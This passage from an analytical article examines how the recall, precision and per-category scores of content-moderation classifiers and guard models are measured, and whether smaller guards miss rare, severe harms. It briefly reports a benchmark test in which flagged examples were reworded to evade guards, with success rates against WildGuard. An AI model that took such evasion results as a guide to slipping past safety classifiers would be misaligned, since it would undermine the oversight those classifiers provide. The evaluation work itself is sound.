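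A test can also overstate a classifier's false-positive rate in use. Test designers often include harmless messages that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing a computer process, and these are harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

Most test sets are also too small to measure low false positive rates precisely. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags three of 10,000 harmless test messages, a rate of 0.03%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.006% to 0.09%. With 80% recall and 400 self-harm prompts per million, precision could be from 27% to 84%.

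Operators can fix this part of the problem with little effort. Nearly all live messages are harmless, so the share of a day's traffic that the classifier flags is an upper limit on the false-positive rate, apart from a little sampling noise. Measuring that share requires no labels. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen flagged messages gives a usable estimate of precision. Missed harmful messages are much harder to count, so operators notice a threshold that is too low much sooner than one that is too high.

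### Why recall is hard to measure

To estimate recall in live traffic, people have to find harmful prompts without relying on the classifier's flags, then check how many the classifier caught. Random sampling does this without bias, but it's slow. Hateful threats make up 0.017% of prompts, so finding 100 of them means labeling about 590,000 prompts on average. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 4,900 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person.

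The resulting estimate is still rough. If the classifier caught 70 of the 100 threats, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, would run from about 60% to 78%. If it caught seven of ten, the interval would run from 40% to 89%. Comparing two classifiers takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 60% recall, a team using separate samples needs about 350 threats in each, or some two million prompts per sample. Running both classifiers on the same threats would reduce that number, but finding the threats would still be most of the work.

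Markov and colleagues used a validation set of about 5,500 samples from production traffic. At the rates in their random sample, a set of that size would contain about five self-harm messages and two hateful threats. Unless they deliberately added harmful messages, the scores for those two categories would be unreliable.

Base rates affect human labels too. Suppose annotators read the million prompts and recognize all 400 about self-harm, but wrongly mark 0.1% of the others. Their list then has 1,400 messages, only 400 of which are about self-harm. A classifier with 80% recall would flag 320 of the real cases and, if its errors are unrelated to theirs, about ten of the mistaken ones. Its measured recall would be 24%. Having someone reread every message on the list takes little work and removes most of this error, but a team that skips this step could blame the classifier for its annotators'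 mistakes.

Stratified sampling reduces the labeling needed. The team divides traffic into groups by score, labels a larger share of the high-scoring groups, and weights each group's results by its actual size. The next table shows the million prompts from the bell-curve example divided into three groups, from which annotators read 10,000 prompts in total.

| Classifier score | Prompts | About self-harm | Labeled | Self-harm found, on average |
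|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 10,316 | 320 | 2,000 | 62 |
| Just below it | 46,600 | 57 | 4,000 | 5 |
| Low | 943,000 | 23 | 4,000 | 0.1 |

A random sample of 10,000 would contain about four self-harm prompts. The stratified sample contains about 67, but almost none come from the low-scoring group, where the classifier's most confident misses are. About nine times in ten, the annotators find no self-harm in that group. If the other two groups come out at their averages, the estimated recall is then 85% instead of the true 80%. If the annotators do find one case in the low-scoring group, it represents 236 others, and the estimate drops to 52%.

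Finding no cases in a sample of 4,000 low-scoring messages also proves little. At 95% confidence, the rate in that group could still be as high as about 0.075%, which would mean some 700 missed messages and a true recall as low as 30%. Reading more low-scoring messages narrows this range, but it is as slow and expensive as random sampling.

Markov and colleagues faced a similar limit when they audited their annotators. They looked for overlooked harm among messages that the model scored above 50%, so they couldn't find harm that both the annotators and the model had missed.

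Another way to find misses is to form the groups with a different signal, such as user reports, keyword searches or a second classifier. This works to the extent that the second signal misses different cases. François and colleagues describe image detectors that combine a nudity detector with an age estimator to find abuse. Such a system can miss abuse in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit, and a second system of the same design would probably miss the same images. A student and its teacher have the same problem if the student learned from the teacher's labels.

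### OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a deployed classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. A model card describes a model's design, tests and limitations. This example illustrates how base rates affect the detection of rare harms, but because the classifier works on images, it doesn't show what a text guard loses by being small.

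ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that the card explains why precision on held-out test data can look very different on real traffic. ROOST, which makes open-source safety tools and connected one of them to the classifier at launch, says organizations need such information to set thresholds and plan for human review.

OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images users uploaded. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, which makes a flagged image about twice as likely to show abuse (1/0.52 ≈ 1.92). An operator could use this gain to roughly halve the review work, or lower the threshold and find more abuse with the same reviewers.

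Neither figure gives the level of precision, which could have risen from 3% to 6% or from 40% to 77%. The figures don't give recall either. Finding as many abusive images as the old tool is reassuring only if the old tool found most of them, and images that both tools missed don't affect the comparison.

Results from early partners, also reported by Newsroom America, show that the meaning of a flag depends on the setting. At fal, a company that hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The fal figure is the classifier's precision at a strict threshold, while the invideo AI figure also depends on the company's rules for banning users, so the difference doesn't show that the classifier performed worse at invideo AI.

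To measure recall, OpenAI could use confirmed material from past cases through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organization that collects reports of child sexual abuse images, instead of searching millions of uploads for a few examples. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to the results by race. The classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups, so it missed 2.5 to 4 times as large a share of the images of Black children.

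Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the test included very few of these images. With only 100, the 95% interval would run from about 51% to 70%, well below the lowest figure for any other group. Rodriguez and colleagues say the gap means that abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected in practice only if the test set is "true to life". They also say that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their developers don't publish such cards.

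Low prevalence in live traffic can't have caused this gap, because recall on a set of known abusive images doesn't depend on how many harmless images surround them. Recall at a single threshold can't show whether the cause is a wrong threshold or a poor representation of these images. Measuring recall and the false-positive rate for each group at several thresholds would help distinguish the two.

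ROOST reports that the card also describes weaker results for the youngest children, and that OpenAI hasn't yet tested the classifier on video. François and colleagues propose that trusted organizations keep a secure set of verified abuse images, run developers' models on it, and report the results by content type and demographic group. This would make recall comparable across classifiers without giving developers access to illegal images. Each operator would still have to measure precision on its own traffic.

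## What published category scores show

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 harmful messages, 9,900 from common categories and 100 from a rare one. A classifier that catches 90% of the common cases and 30% of the rare ones has a pooled recall of 89.4%. Pooled recall would be 89.1% if it caught none of the rare cases and 90.1% if it caught all of them, so performance on the rare category can change pooled recall by at most one percentage point.

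A plain average over categories is more sensitive but still ambiguous. A classifier that catches 90% of nine categories and 30% of a tenth averages 84%, the same as one that catches 84% of every category. Only separate scores can show whether a classifier does worse on rare and severe categories.

### OpenAI's subcategory scores

OpenAI's June 2026 information sheet for its moderation model lists an AUPRC for each of 13 categories. The scores date from the model's release in September 2024, but OpenAI still offers the model. Seven of the categories are narrower and mostly more serious versions of another category, and each of the seven scores lower than the broader category.

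| Parent category | AUPRC | Subcategory | AUPRC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening harassment | 0.637 | −0.195 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Self-harm instructions | 0.673 | −0.168 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Hateful threats | 0.711 | −0.079 |
| Sexual content | 0.950 | Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 | −0.078 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic violence | 0.822 | −0.053 |
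| Illicit acts | 0.747 | Violent illicit acts | 0.725 | −0.022 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Self-harm intent | 0.826 | −0.015 |

The gap in all seven comparisons is weaker evidence than it seems that the model handles severe harm worse. AUPRC depends on the share of harmful items in the test set, and a subcategory can't have more examples than its parent, so some gap would probably appear even if the model ranked both equally well.

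The earlier bell-curve model of scores shows roughly how large that gap could be. If the curves are far enough apart to give 80% recall at a 4% false-positive rate, varying only the share of harmful items in the test set changes AUPRC as follows.

| Share of harmful items | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 |
| 5% | 0.75 |
| 2.5% | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.52 |

If self-harm made up 10% of the test set and self-harm instructions a quarter of that, the smaller share alone would lower the score from 0.84 to 0.66, about the gap OpenAI reports. Similarly, if messages expressing an intent to self-harm were half as common as self-harm in general, their expected score would be 0.75. The reported score of 0.826 would then mean that the model distinguishes these messages from other content better than it does self-harm as a whole.

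Class counts would show how much of each gap is arithmetic, but OpenAI's sheet doesn't give any. It links to a public test set, which OpenAI's *moderation api release* (2022) describes as 1,680 texts with labels for eight categories. Four of the seven subcategories, including the two with the largest gaps, have no labels there, so outsiders can't count their examples. The description gives no totals for the other three. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) counts 522 unsafe texts in the whole set, or an average of roughly 100 for each of the five broad categories if they don't overlap. Some texts lack labels for some categories, so the number of usable texts can also vary by category.

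OpenAI could remove most of this problem by randomly discarding examples of the parent category until it is as rare in the test as the subcategory, and then comparing the two scores.

A second difficulty is that the "harmless" examples in a subcategory's test include the rest of the parent category. To score well on threatening harassment, the model has to rank threats above both ordinary insults and harmless text. A threat that the model mistakes for ordinary harassment lowers the subcategory's AUPRC, but an operator who blocks all harassment still catches it. The gaps therefore partly measure how well the model grades severity, which matters less to that operator than how much severe harm gets through.

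Comparing categories from different families weakens the pattern further. Sexual content involving minors, among the most severe categories in the policy, has the third-highest score of the 13, above the overall categories for hate, harassment and self-harm. Illicit acts, one of the broadest categories, has the fifth-lowest score.

Older results from production traffic don't show that rarer categories score worse. Markov and colleagues trained a model on public, synthetic and production examples and tested it on messages from OpenAI's traffic. Across the eight categories, the rank correlation between frequency in their random sample and AUPRC was exactly zero. Hateful threats, the rarest category in that sample, had an AUPRC of 0.851, slightly above the 0.843 for hate, while harassment, the second most common, had only 0.453.

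This is weak evidence against a link, because eight categories are too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation in either direction, and the validation set may have contained only a handful of hateful threats. But it shows that the consistent ordering in OpenAI's newer figures needn't hold on other data.

### Tests on balanced data

A test with the same number of examples in every category avoids the problem of unequal shares. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 24 systems on 100 harmful prompts for each of 11 categories, plus 300 harmless prompts. The systems were either dedicated guards or general-purpose language models asked to act as guards. A harmful prompt counted as caught if the system flagged it, even under the wrong category.

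The table shows the percentage caught, first as an average over all 24 systems and then for two individual systems. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B is small enough to count as a cheap classifier. The researchers ran it in a strict mode that treats "controversial" text as harmful. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Category | All systems | OpenAI's moderation model | Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B |
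|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity and quality | 65.7 | 47.2 | 85.0 |
| Hate speech | 73.3 | 76.0 | 85.6 |
| Harmful manipulation | 74.4 | 38.0 | 91.0 |
| Privacy | 76.1 | 46.2 | 93.0 |
| Self-harm | 77.6 | 87.4 | 79.8 |
| Cyber offenses | 85.9 | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| Sexual content | 86.5 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| Illegal activities | 86.9 | 84.0 | 96.0 |
| Physical harm | 90.1 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| CBRN | 90.5 | 88.0 | 99.0 |
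| Harm to minors | 90.6 | 95.0 | 97.0 |

The systems did best on harm to minors and weapons of mass destruction, which are among the most severe categories. They did worst on "integrity and quality", a loosely defined category that includes a request for ways to take credit for a colleague's work. The self-harm results are closer to what we would expect if classifiers struggled with severe harms. The small guard missed about one self-harm prompt in five, its worst result in any category, although the 95% interval for its detection rate (71% to 87%) overlaps with those of several other categories.

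OpenAI's taxonomy largely explains its model's distinct pattern of scores. Its policy has no category for privacy or for manipulation in general, and the model caught fewer than half the prompts in either. It caught only 68% of the prompts in sexual content, its best category by AUPRC. OpenAI defines that category as material meant to arouse, while the benchmark also includes questions such as how to avoid being recognized at an orgy. A model can therefore score best on a category in one test and get a mediocre score on a category of the same name in another.

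Waibl and colleagues also listed each system's "blind spots", meaning categories where its catch rate was at least 20 points below its overall rate. They found 30 across tests on prompts and answers. Twelve were in integrity and quality, and seven were in harmful manipulation. None were in physical harm, harm to minors or CBRN. The three in self-harm all belonged to general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Claude. With 100 prompts per category, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so some borderline cases may be noise.

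The high scores for severe categories come with two qualifications. The researchers left out borderline prompts, so the test measures how well systems catch clear requests. Indirect requests may be much harder to catch, especially those about self-harm. For ethical reasons, the researchers also declined to write prompts about harm to minors by hand, so they used more machine-generated ones. Most systems scored slightly higher on generated prompts, by a median of 2.8 points, which could account for a small part of that category's lead.

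*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on a much more detailed list of harms. The team drew more than 400 risk categories from over 150 published policies in eight domains, including social media, finance and cybersecurity. They used language models with few restrictions to write texts that broke a given rule, then had each text rewritten as a harmless one on the same topic, so half the examples in every category are harmful.

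F1 still varied across categories, with a standard deviation generally above 10 points, so gaps of 20 points between two categories are not unusual. Under Instagram's policy, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. A guard that flagged everything would score 0.667 on this data. A guard with an F1 of 0.273 and a precision between 0.5 and 1 would catch 16% to 19% of violations.

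The researchers take such differences as a sign that developers underrepresent some risks when they build guards. That may be right, but the researchers compare the guards' test scores, not their training data. A guard can also do badly on misrepresentation because its taxonomy lacks that category. Llama Guard 4, for example, had an F1 of 0.835 on cybersecurity rules but 0.053 on rules drawn from the EU's AI Act, which cover practices quite unlike ordinary harmful requests.

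From the first version of Llama Guard to the fourth, average F1 over 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605. Scores also rose in three categories that Kang and colleagues describe as long-tail: misinformation (0.045 to 0.692), platform abuse (0.151 to 0.440) and cybersecurity (0.472 to 0.797). Hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version, then fell to 0.734 in the fourth. Kang and colleagues recommend reporting common and emerging risks separately, since an average can hide a decline in one group when the other improves.

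Some of the low F1 scores probably come from high flagging thresholds. In the social media domain, average precision was 0.701 and average recall 0.479, although half the examples were harmful. A guard that seldom flags doubtful messages may still rank harmful messages above harmless ones reasonably well in a weak category. The researchers couldn't check this with AUPRC because several commercial guards output only a label, not a score.

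Kang and colleagues found evidence against the idea that guards are least reliable on severe harms. They took examples that the five strongest guards had all flagged and altered them to evade detection. Among the examples based on the AI Act, evasion worked less often for the eight categories of practice that the law prohibits than for those it regulates less strictly. Against WildGuard, an open guard from the Allen Institute for AI, evasion succeeded on 31.5% of all the AI Act examples but on almost none in the prohibited categories. The researchers suggest that severe cases have a clearer meaning, which makes a guard's verdict harder to change.

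The test can't show that guards detect more severe harm in the first place, because it began with examples that all five had caught. It also equates severity with legal status, but the prohibited practices include deception and subliminal manipulation, which few people would rank with child abuse or mass-casualty weapons.

### Which developers publish category scores

The clearest reports give both a score and the number of test examples, or support, for every category. Cruz Filho and colleagues do this for their seven categories, whose support ranges from 76 to 300 prompts. Support doesn't predict the score well. Two categories have 100 prompts each, but the four strongest models scored between 0.54 and 0.68 on one and between 0.32 and 0.38 on the other. Low scores on the three weakest categories keep these models' macro-F1 near 0.50, which hides their better results on the other four.

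*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter guard for text and images named the right category for 2,990 of 3,900 harmful examples, or 76.7%. It was right for 88 of 103 examples of defamation but only 60 of 114 involving false beliefs, a 33-point difference between categories with similar numbers of examples. The report also shows which categories the guard confused. For example, it labeled 26 examples of unfair content as toxic, but a system that blocks both categories would still have caught them.

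Many other releases concentrate on averages over whole benchmarks:

- *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 for each benchmark and an average weighted by sample count, so the largest benchmarks dominate.
- *HaloGuard 1.0* gives its 0.8-billion-parameter guard a macro-F1 of 90.9, but that is an average over seven benchmarks. A reader could easily take it for an average over harm categories.
- Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, define 13 harm categories for a guard specializing in finance, medicine and law. Their headline comparisons are for prompts and responses as a whole.
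- Yu and colleagues publish one categorization accuracy figure per dataset.
- Machlovi and colleagues mainly report safe-or-unsafe results, despite their 106 categories.

*CHILLGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for Chinese text, uses F1 on a single "unsafe" class as its main measure. It rejects accuracy as misleading on imbalanced data, but this F1 can mislead for the same reason, because a few common harms within the unsafe class can determine the score.

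Good benchmark results also don't validate a guard's category labels. Zaratiana and colleagues acknowledge this about their small encoder and describe its machine-generated category labels as weak supervision. Their main benchmarks test only whether the guard recognizes harm and don't depend on those labels.

Some publications give counts but not the matching scores. For one of its tasks, *BingoGuard* (2025) lists 2,279 examples about privacy, 327 about self-harm, 295 about weapons and 12 about intellectual property. With only 12 examples, a guard has had almost no chance to learn the intellectual property category. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, gives the frequency of every violation among its 980 unsafe examples, many of which have more than one label.

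*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), a comparison of safety taxonomies, found that WildGuard's developers had published only names and counts for categories such as cyberattacks, sexual content and physical harm. Without definitions, readers can't tell whether "sexual content" includes sex education, so the category's count is hard to use and a score for it is hard to compare with anyone else's.

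Averages can also mislead when models are tested across languages or dialects. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tests how safely Arabic language models respond to the same harmful prompts in standard Arabic and five regional varieties. The researchers found that a model's overall change between varieties could hide a decline in particular harm categories. The study tested models' answers, not guards' accuracy, but a guard's recall on self-harm in English is similarly poor evidence of its recall in Egyptian Arabic.

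### What a sufficient report would contain

To show whether a guard fails on rare harms, its developer would have to publish each category's definition, the number of test examples and their source. The results table should have separate rows for severe subclasses, even if the guard has no separate output for them. It should also include training counts and whether people or another model supplied the labels. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a category has too few examples or is hard to define.

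A report is more useful if it gives two recall figures for each category. The first is the share of the category's examples that the guard flagged for any reason, from which an operator can see how much gets through. The second is the share that the guard assigned to the right category, which matters if the operator responds differently to each one, such as by showing a helpline for self-harm and suspending the account for fraud. Both should be measured at the threshold the developer ships and reported with confidence intervals. Readers can use an AUPRC to judge whether a different threshold would help, provided the report also gives the share of harmful items in the test.

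Measuring false alarms requires a separate sample of ordinary traffic. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) is a partial example. Its benchmark draws on 1.14 billion posts from the social network Bluesky and includes 1,000 chosen at random, which keeps harm at its natural frequency. To look for harm that moderators missed, it also includes 1,000 unlabeled posts that closely resemble ones Bluesky's moderators had labeled. Another 1,000 come from verified organizations such as news outlets and universities, where almost any flag is a false alarm.

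If 0.04% of posts fall into a harm category, a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain none. The developer therefore also needs a set of known harmful cases for each rare category, collected without relying on the guard being tested.

As an invented example, such a report's entry for self-harm instructions might list 300 test cases from user reports, each labeled by two people. The guard flagged 240 of them (80% recall, with an interval of 75% to 84%) and named the right category for 190. It wrongly flagged 12 of 20,000 harmless messages from ordinary traffic as self-harm instructions. The training data had 900 examples of the category, all labeled by a larger model.

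## Whether larger guard models do better on the same categories

If compression makes small classifiers miss rare harms, a larger model with the same training should catch more of them, and the improvement should be largest in rare categories. If the cause is a vague category definition, large and small models should both do poorly. If the cause is a badly chosen threshold, the gap between the models should disappear when both run at the same false-positive rate. Comparing guard models of different sizes can therefore separate compression from the other explanations, but only if the models differ in nothing but size, and few published comparisons meet that condition.

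### One teacher and its students

Cruz Filho and colleagues compared a large model with very small ones on the same seven categories. They trained five neural networks on the labels that Llama Guard 3 8B had given to about 97,000 prompts. Two had about 4 million parameters and started from random weights. Two were encoders, MiniLM (22 million) and DistilBERT (66 million), and the largest was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a generative model with half a billion parameters. As a non-neural baseline, they also trained a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and short character sequences.

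The test set has 6,361 prompts, with labels from existing benchmarks rather than from the teacher. 1,585 were used to choose between models, 1,176 come from the public standard behind the taxonomy, 3,000 have adversarial wording, and 600 are harmless, many chosen because they look harmful. The table gives F1 on the 1,176 prompts from that standard.

| Category | Test prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | Llama Guard 3 1B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | DistilBERT 66M | MiniLM 22M |
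|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.610 | 0.698 | 0.703 | 0.668 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.634 | 0.463 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.762 | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.616 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.366 | 0.424 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.407 | 0.419 | 0.309 | 0.294 |
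| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.366 | 0.354 | 0.323 | 0.296 |
| Macro-F1 | 1,176 | 0.556 | 0.545 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.499 |

On self-harm, the rarest category in training, F1 fell from 0.684 in the teacher to 0.542 in the 0.5-billion-parameter student. This was that student's largest drop in any category, as the compression explanation predicts. But DistilBERT, with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 0.671, its smallest drop in any category. With 100 test prompts, each self-harm score has a margin of error of roughly ±8 points, so the teacher's lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter student is probably real, but its lead over the two encoders could easily be due to chance.

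The networks' design may explain this better than their size. The encoders compute a separate score for each category, and class weights act directly on those scores, whereas Qwen generates its verdict as text. Qwen's training also updated only 8.8 million added parameters, in a single pass over the data, with prompts cut to 128 tokens. If the team trained all 66 million of DistilBERT's parameters, as is usual, they trained far fewer in Qwen, even though it is the larger student.

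The two Llama Guards have almost the same macro-F1, but their scores differ widely by category. The 8-billion-parameter model leads by 16.5 points on physical harm and by 7 on self-harm, and trails by 12 on hate and defamation. It also flags 4.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model. In an earlier trial to choose a teacher, the smaller model mostly failed to produce self-harm labels at all, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 0.616 here.

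Every model did poorly on harmful advice. Recall on the full benchmark was near 14% and F1 was about 0.20, which implies a precision of about 0.35, so most of the prompts the models put in this category did not belong there. In the table, the three generative models scored between 0.41 and 0.42 on the standard prompts and the encoders scored about 0.30. Performance therefore depends somewhat on the model, though 76 prompts are too few to say much more.

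These F1 scores also don't penalize a model for flagging harmless text. The 1,176 standard prompts are all harmful, so a false alarm can only come from another harm category. The word-frequency baseline reached a macro-F1 of 0.529, higher than every neural student, while flagging 25% of the harmless prompts.

Counting any flag as a block brings the harmless prompts back in. On the whole benchmark, DistilBERT blocked 77.1% of harmful prompts, the teacher 73.6% and the 0.5-billion-parameter student 70.8%. Their false-positive rates follow the same order, at 10.3%, 4.8% and 3.8%, so part of DistilBERT's lead comes from flagging more of everything. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a model with recall $R$ at a false-positive rate $F$ would have, at another rate $F'$, a recall of

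$$R'=\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(R)-\Phi^{-1}(F)+\Phi^{-1}(F')\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the teacher's rate of 4.8%, this gives about 74% for the 0.5-billion-parameter student, the same as the teacher, and only 63% for DistilBERT. The estimate is rough, since it depends on 600 harmless prompts and an idealized shape. But it reverses the ranking of the two students, so the published recall figures can't settle which of them detects harm better.

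Most misses were labeled "safe", and this happened most often with hate and defamation, followed by illicit acts. Both categories had more training examples than self-harm.

### Rebalancing or a lower threshold

Cruz Filho and colleagues retrained one of the 4-million-parameter networks several times, changing one part of their method each time to see which mattered. Their standard method uses square-root class weights capped at 12, which gives self-harm a weight of about 8, and removing the weights had a large effect.

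| | With class weights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm F1 | 0.573 | 0.196 |
| Macro-F1, standard prompts | 0.422 | 0.251 |
| Macro-F1, adversarial prompts | 0.534 | 0.391 |
| Share of harmful prompts blocked | 48.7% | 26.0% |
| False-positive rate | 16.7% | 9.0% |

Without class weights, self-harm F1 fell by 0.377, more than twice the fall in average F1. The researchers call rebalancing the one decisive part of their method. However, they scored every model at a threshold of 0.5, and class weights act much like a lower threshold. In theory, a weight of 8 has the same effect as lowering the threshold to about 0.11, so the unweighted network might have recovered much of the loss at that threshold.

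According to the bell-curve formula, the weighted network would block about 34% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 9%. The unweighted one blocked 26%. By this estimate, the change of cut-off accounts for nearly two thirds of the lost recall. The rest could be a real loss in how well the network ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, which is plausible in so small a network, or a result of the idealized curves. AUPRC for each category, or a comparison with tuned thresholds, would show which. The team decided against tuning because its development prompts are all harmful, so any search for the best threshold would have lowered it without counting the extra false alarms.

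The team trained each version only once, but the drop is too large to be noise. The same type of network scored a macro-F1 of 0.451 in the main comparison and 0.422 here, which gives some idea of how much scores vary between runs. Leaving out the team's label corrections, which mostly concern personal data, changed self-harm F1 by 0.049.

A similar shift may have occurred when the team quantized the 0.5-billion-parameter student to 8 bits. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.503 to 0.467, and the researchers suggest that borderline verdicts crossed the fixed threshold. They don't report which categories' scores fell most.

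Nobody has measured the accuracy of the translated test labels, which adds further uncertainty. Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that a systematic error would affect every model alike and leave their order unchanged. That is reasonable for models that learned from the same teacher, but less certain for a comparison between categories, since the translation may be accurate for self-harm and poor for harmful advice.

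### Fourteen guards of different sizes

Size seems to hardly matter in a broader comparison. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open guards with between 110 million and 20 billion parameters on 79,331 texts. Qwen Guard, with 4 billion parameters, had the highest recall, catching 84% of the unsafe texts. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, caught 33%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion, caught 25%. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of model size was 0.21.

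With only 14 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The models were also built for different tasks. Of the four with fewer than a billion parameters, only DuoGuard, with 0.5 billion, covers a full safety taxonomy. The other three detect general toxicity, impoliteness and hate speech, respectively.

The next table compares DuoGuard's recall, in percent, with the average of four general guards of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Nemotron Safety, WildGuard, MD-Judge and Granite Guardian) and with the largest model in the study.

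| Category | All 14 guards | DuoGuard 0.5B | Four guards of 7–8B | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 78 | 88 | 95 | 61 |
| Violence | 71 | 84 | 95 | 37 |
| Hate speech | 62 | 64 | 77 | 34 |
| Sexual content | 59 | 64 | 75 | 27 |
| Health misinformation | 57 | 68 | 76 | 22 |
| Harassment | 54 | 76 | 64 | 23 |
| Profanity | 51 | 77 | 67 | 9 |
| Threats | 43 | 24 | 60 | 11 |

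Self-harm has 173 test samples, fewer than any other category, but the guards detected it best. A small test sample makes a score less certain but doesn't make the category harder to detect. The study doesn't report how common self-harm was in each guard's training data. Most of the other categories have thousands of samples and are common kinds of toxic text, so the comparison provides little evidence about rare harms.

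DuoGuard trails the larger guards by 36 points on threats but beats them on harassment and profanity. An average score would hide this unevenness. Threats are one of the study's larger categories, so a shortage of test examples can't explain the gap.

Differences between data sources may matter as much as differences between harms. All the self-harm samples come from BeaverTails, which has human labels. The threat samples come mainly from RealToxicityPrompts, where a text counts as unsafe if an automated toxicity score exceeds 0.5. WildGuard caught 93% of the unsafe texts in BeaverTails and 67% of those in RealToxicityPrompts.

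Much of the spread in recall also comes from how readily each guard flags text as unsafe. Qwen Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have cut its recall from 84% to 47% and moved it from first place to tenth. The published precision and recall imply that Qwen Guard flagged about 46% of the safe texts, DuoGuard 24% and gpt-oss-safeguard 7%. If all three flagged 46%, the bell-curve formula would give DuoGuard a recall of about 83%, almost the same as Qwen Guard's, and gpt-oss-safeguard about 75%. At equal false-positive rates, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard no longer looks three times worse than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen Guard, although a rate of 46% would be useless in practice.

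### Comparisons within one family

Guards from the same family usually share a taxonomy, a general design and much of their training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing guards from different families. Waibl and colleagues made the most useful comparison by category. They tested Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmful answers per category. The figures are the percentages of harmful prompts and answers each model caught. The answers don't include hate speech.

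| Category | Prompts, 0.6B | Prompts, 8B | Answers, 0.6B | Answers, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 79.8 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| Integrity and quality | 85.0 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| Hate speech | 85.6 | 85.0 | – | – |
| Harmful manipulation | 91.0 | 93.0 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| Privacy | 93.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| Cyber offenses | 96.0 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| Illegal activities | 96.0 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
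| Physical harm | 97.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Harm to minors | 97.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| CBRN weapons | 99.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| Sexual content | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |

The larger model's detection rate was 11 points higher on self-harm prompts and an average of 1.3 points higher in the other ten categories. This is the best published sign that shrinking a guard model can weaken detection in one severe category while barely changing the average.

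The gap on self-harm is only a sign, though. If the two models' results were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in a given category about 2% of the time, and in at least one of 11 categories about a fifth of the time. Both models read the same prompts, so counting the prompts on which they disagreed would give a sharper test. The self-harm gap also shrinks to 3 points for answers, the same as the average gap for answers. One possible reason is that people hint at self-harm in prompts, while harmful answers spell it out. One test prompt, for instance, asks about not waking from a "slumber" and never mentions suicide.

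The choice of setting affected recall more than model size did. These figures count "controversial" verdicts as harmful. Counting them as harmless lowers recall on prompts by about 12 points, from 94.9% to 82.3% for the larger model and from 92.7% to 80.6% for the smaller one. The larger model leads by only about 2 points under either setting. Model family also matters. The 0.6-billion-parameter model caught more harmful prompts than the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 (70.4%) or the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard (89.0%).

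*CHILLGuard* tests the effect of size more cleanly, in Chinese. It trained guards of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters by the same method on 405,007 examples. Its 31 harm categories have roughly equal numbers of training examples, so rarity can't explain the differences in F1.

| Group of categories | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political harms, terrorism, violence and pornography | 0.822 | 0.905 | 0.907 |
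| Discrimination | 0.839 | 0.905 | 0.908 |
| Commercial violations | 0.739 | 0.814 | 0.824 |
| Violations of personal rights | 0.888 | 0.920 | 0.923 |
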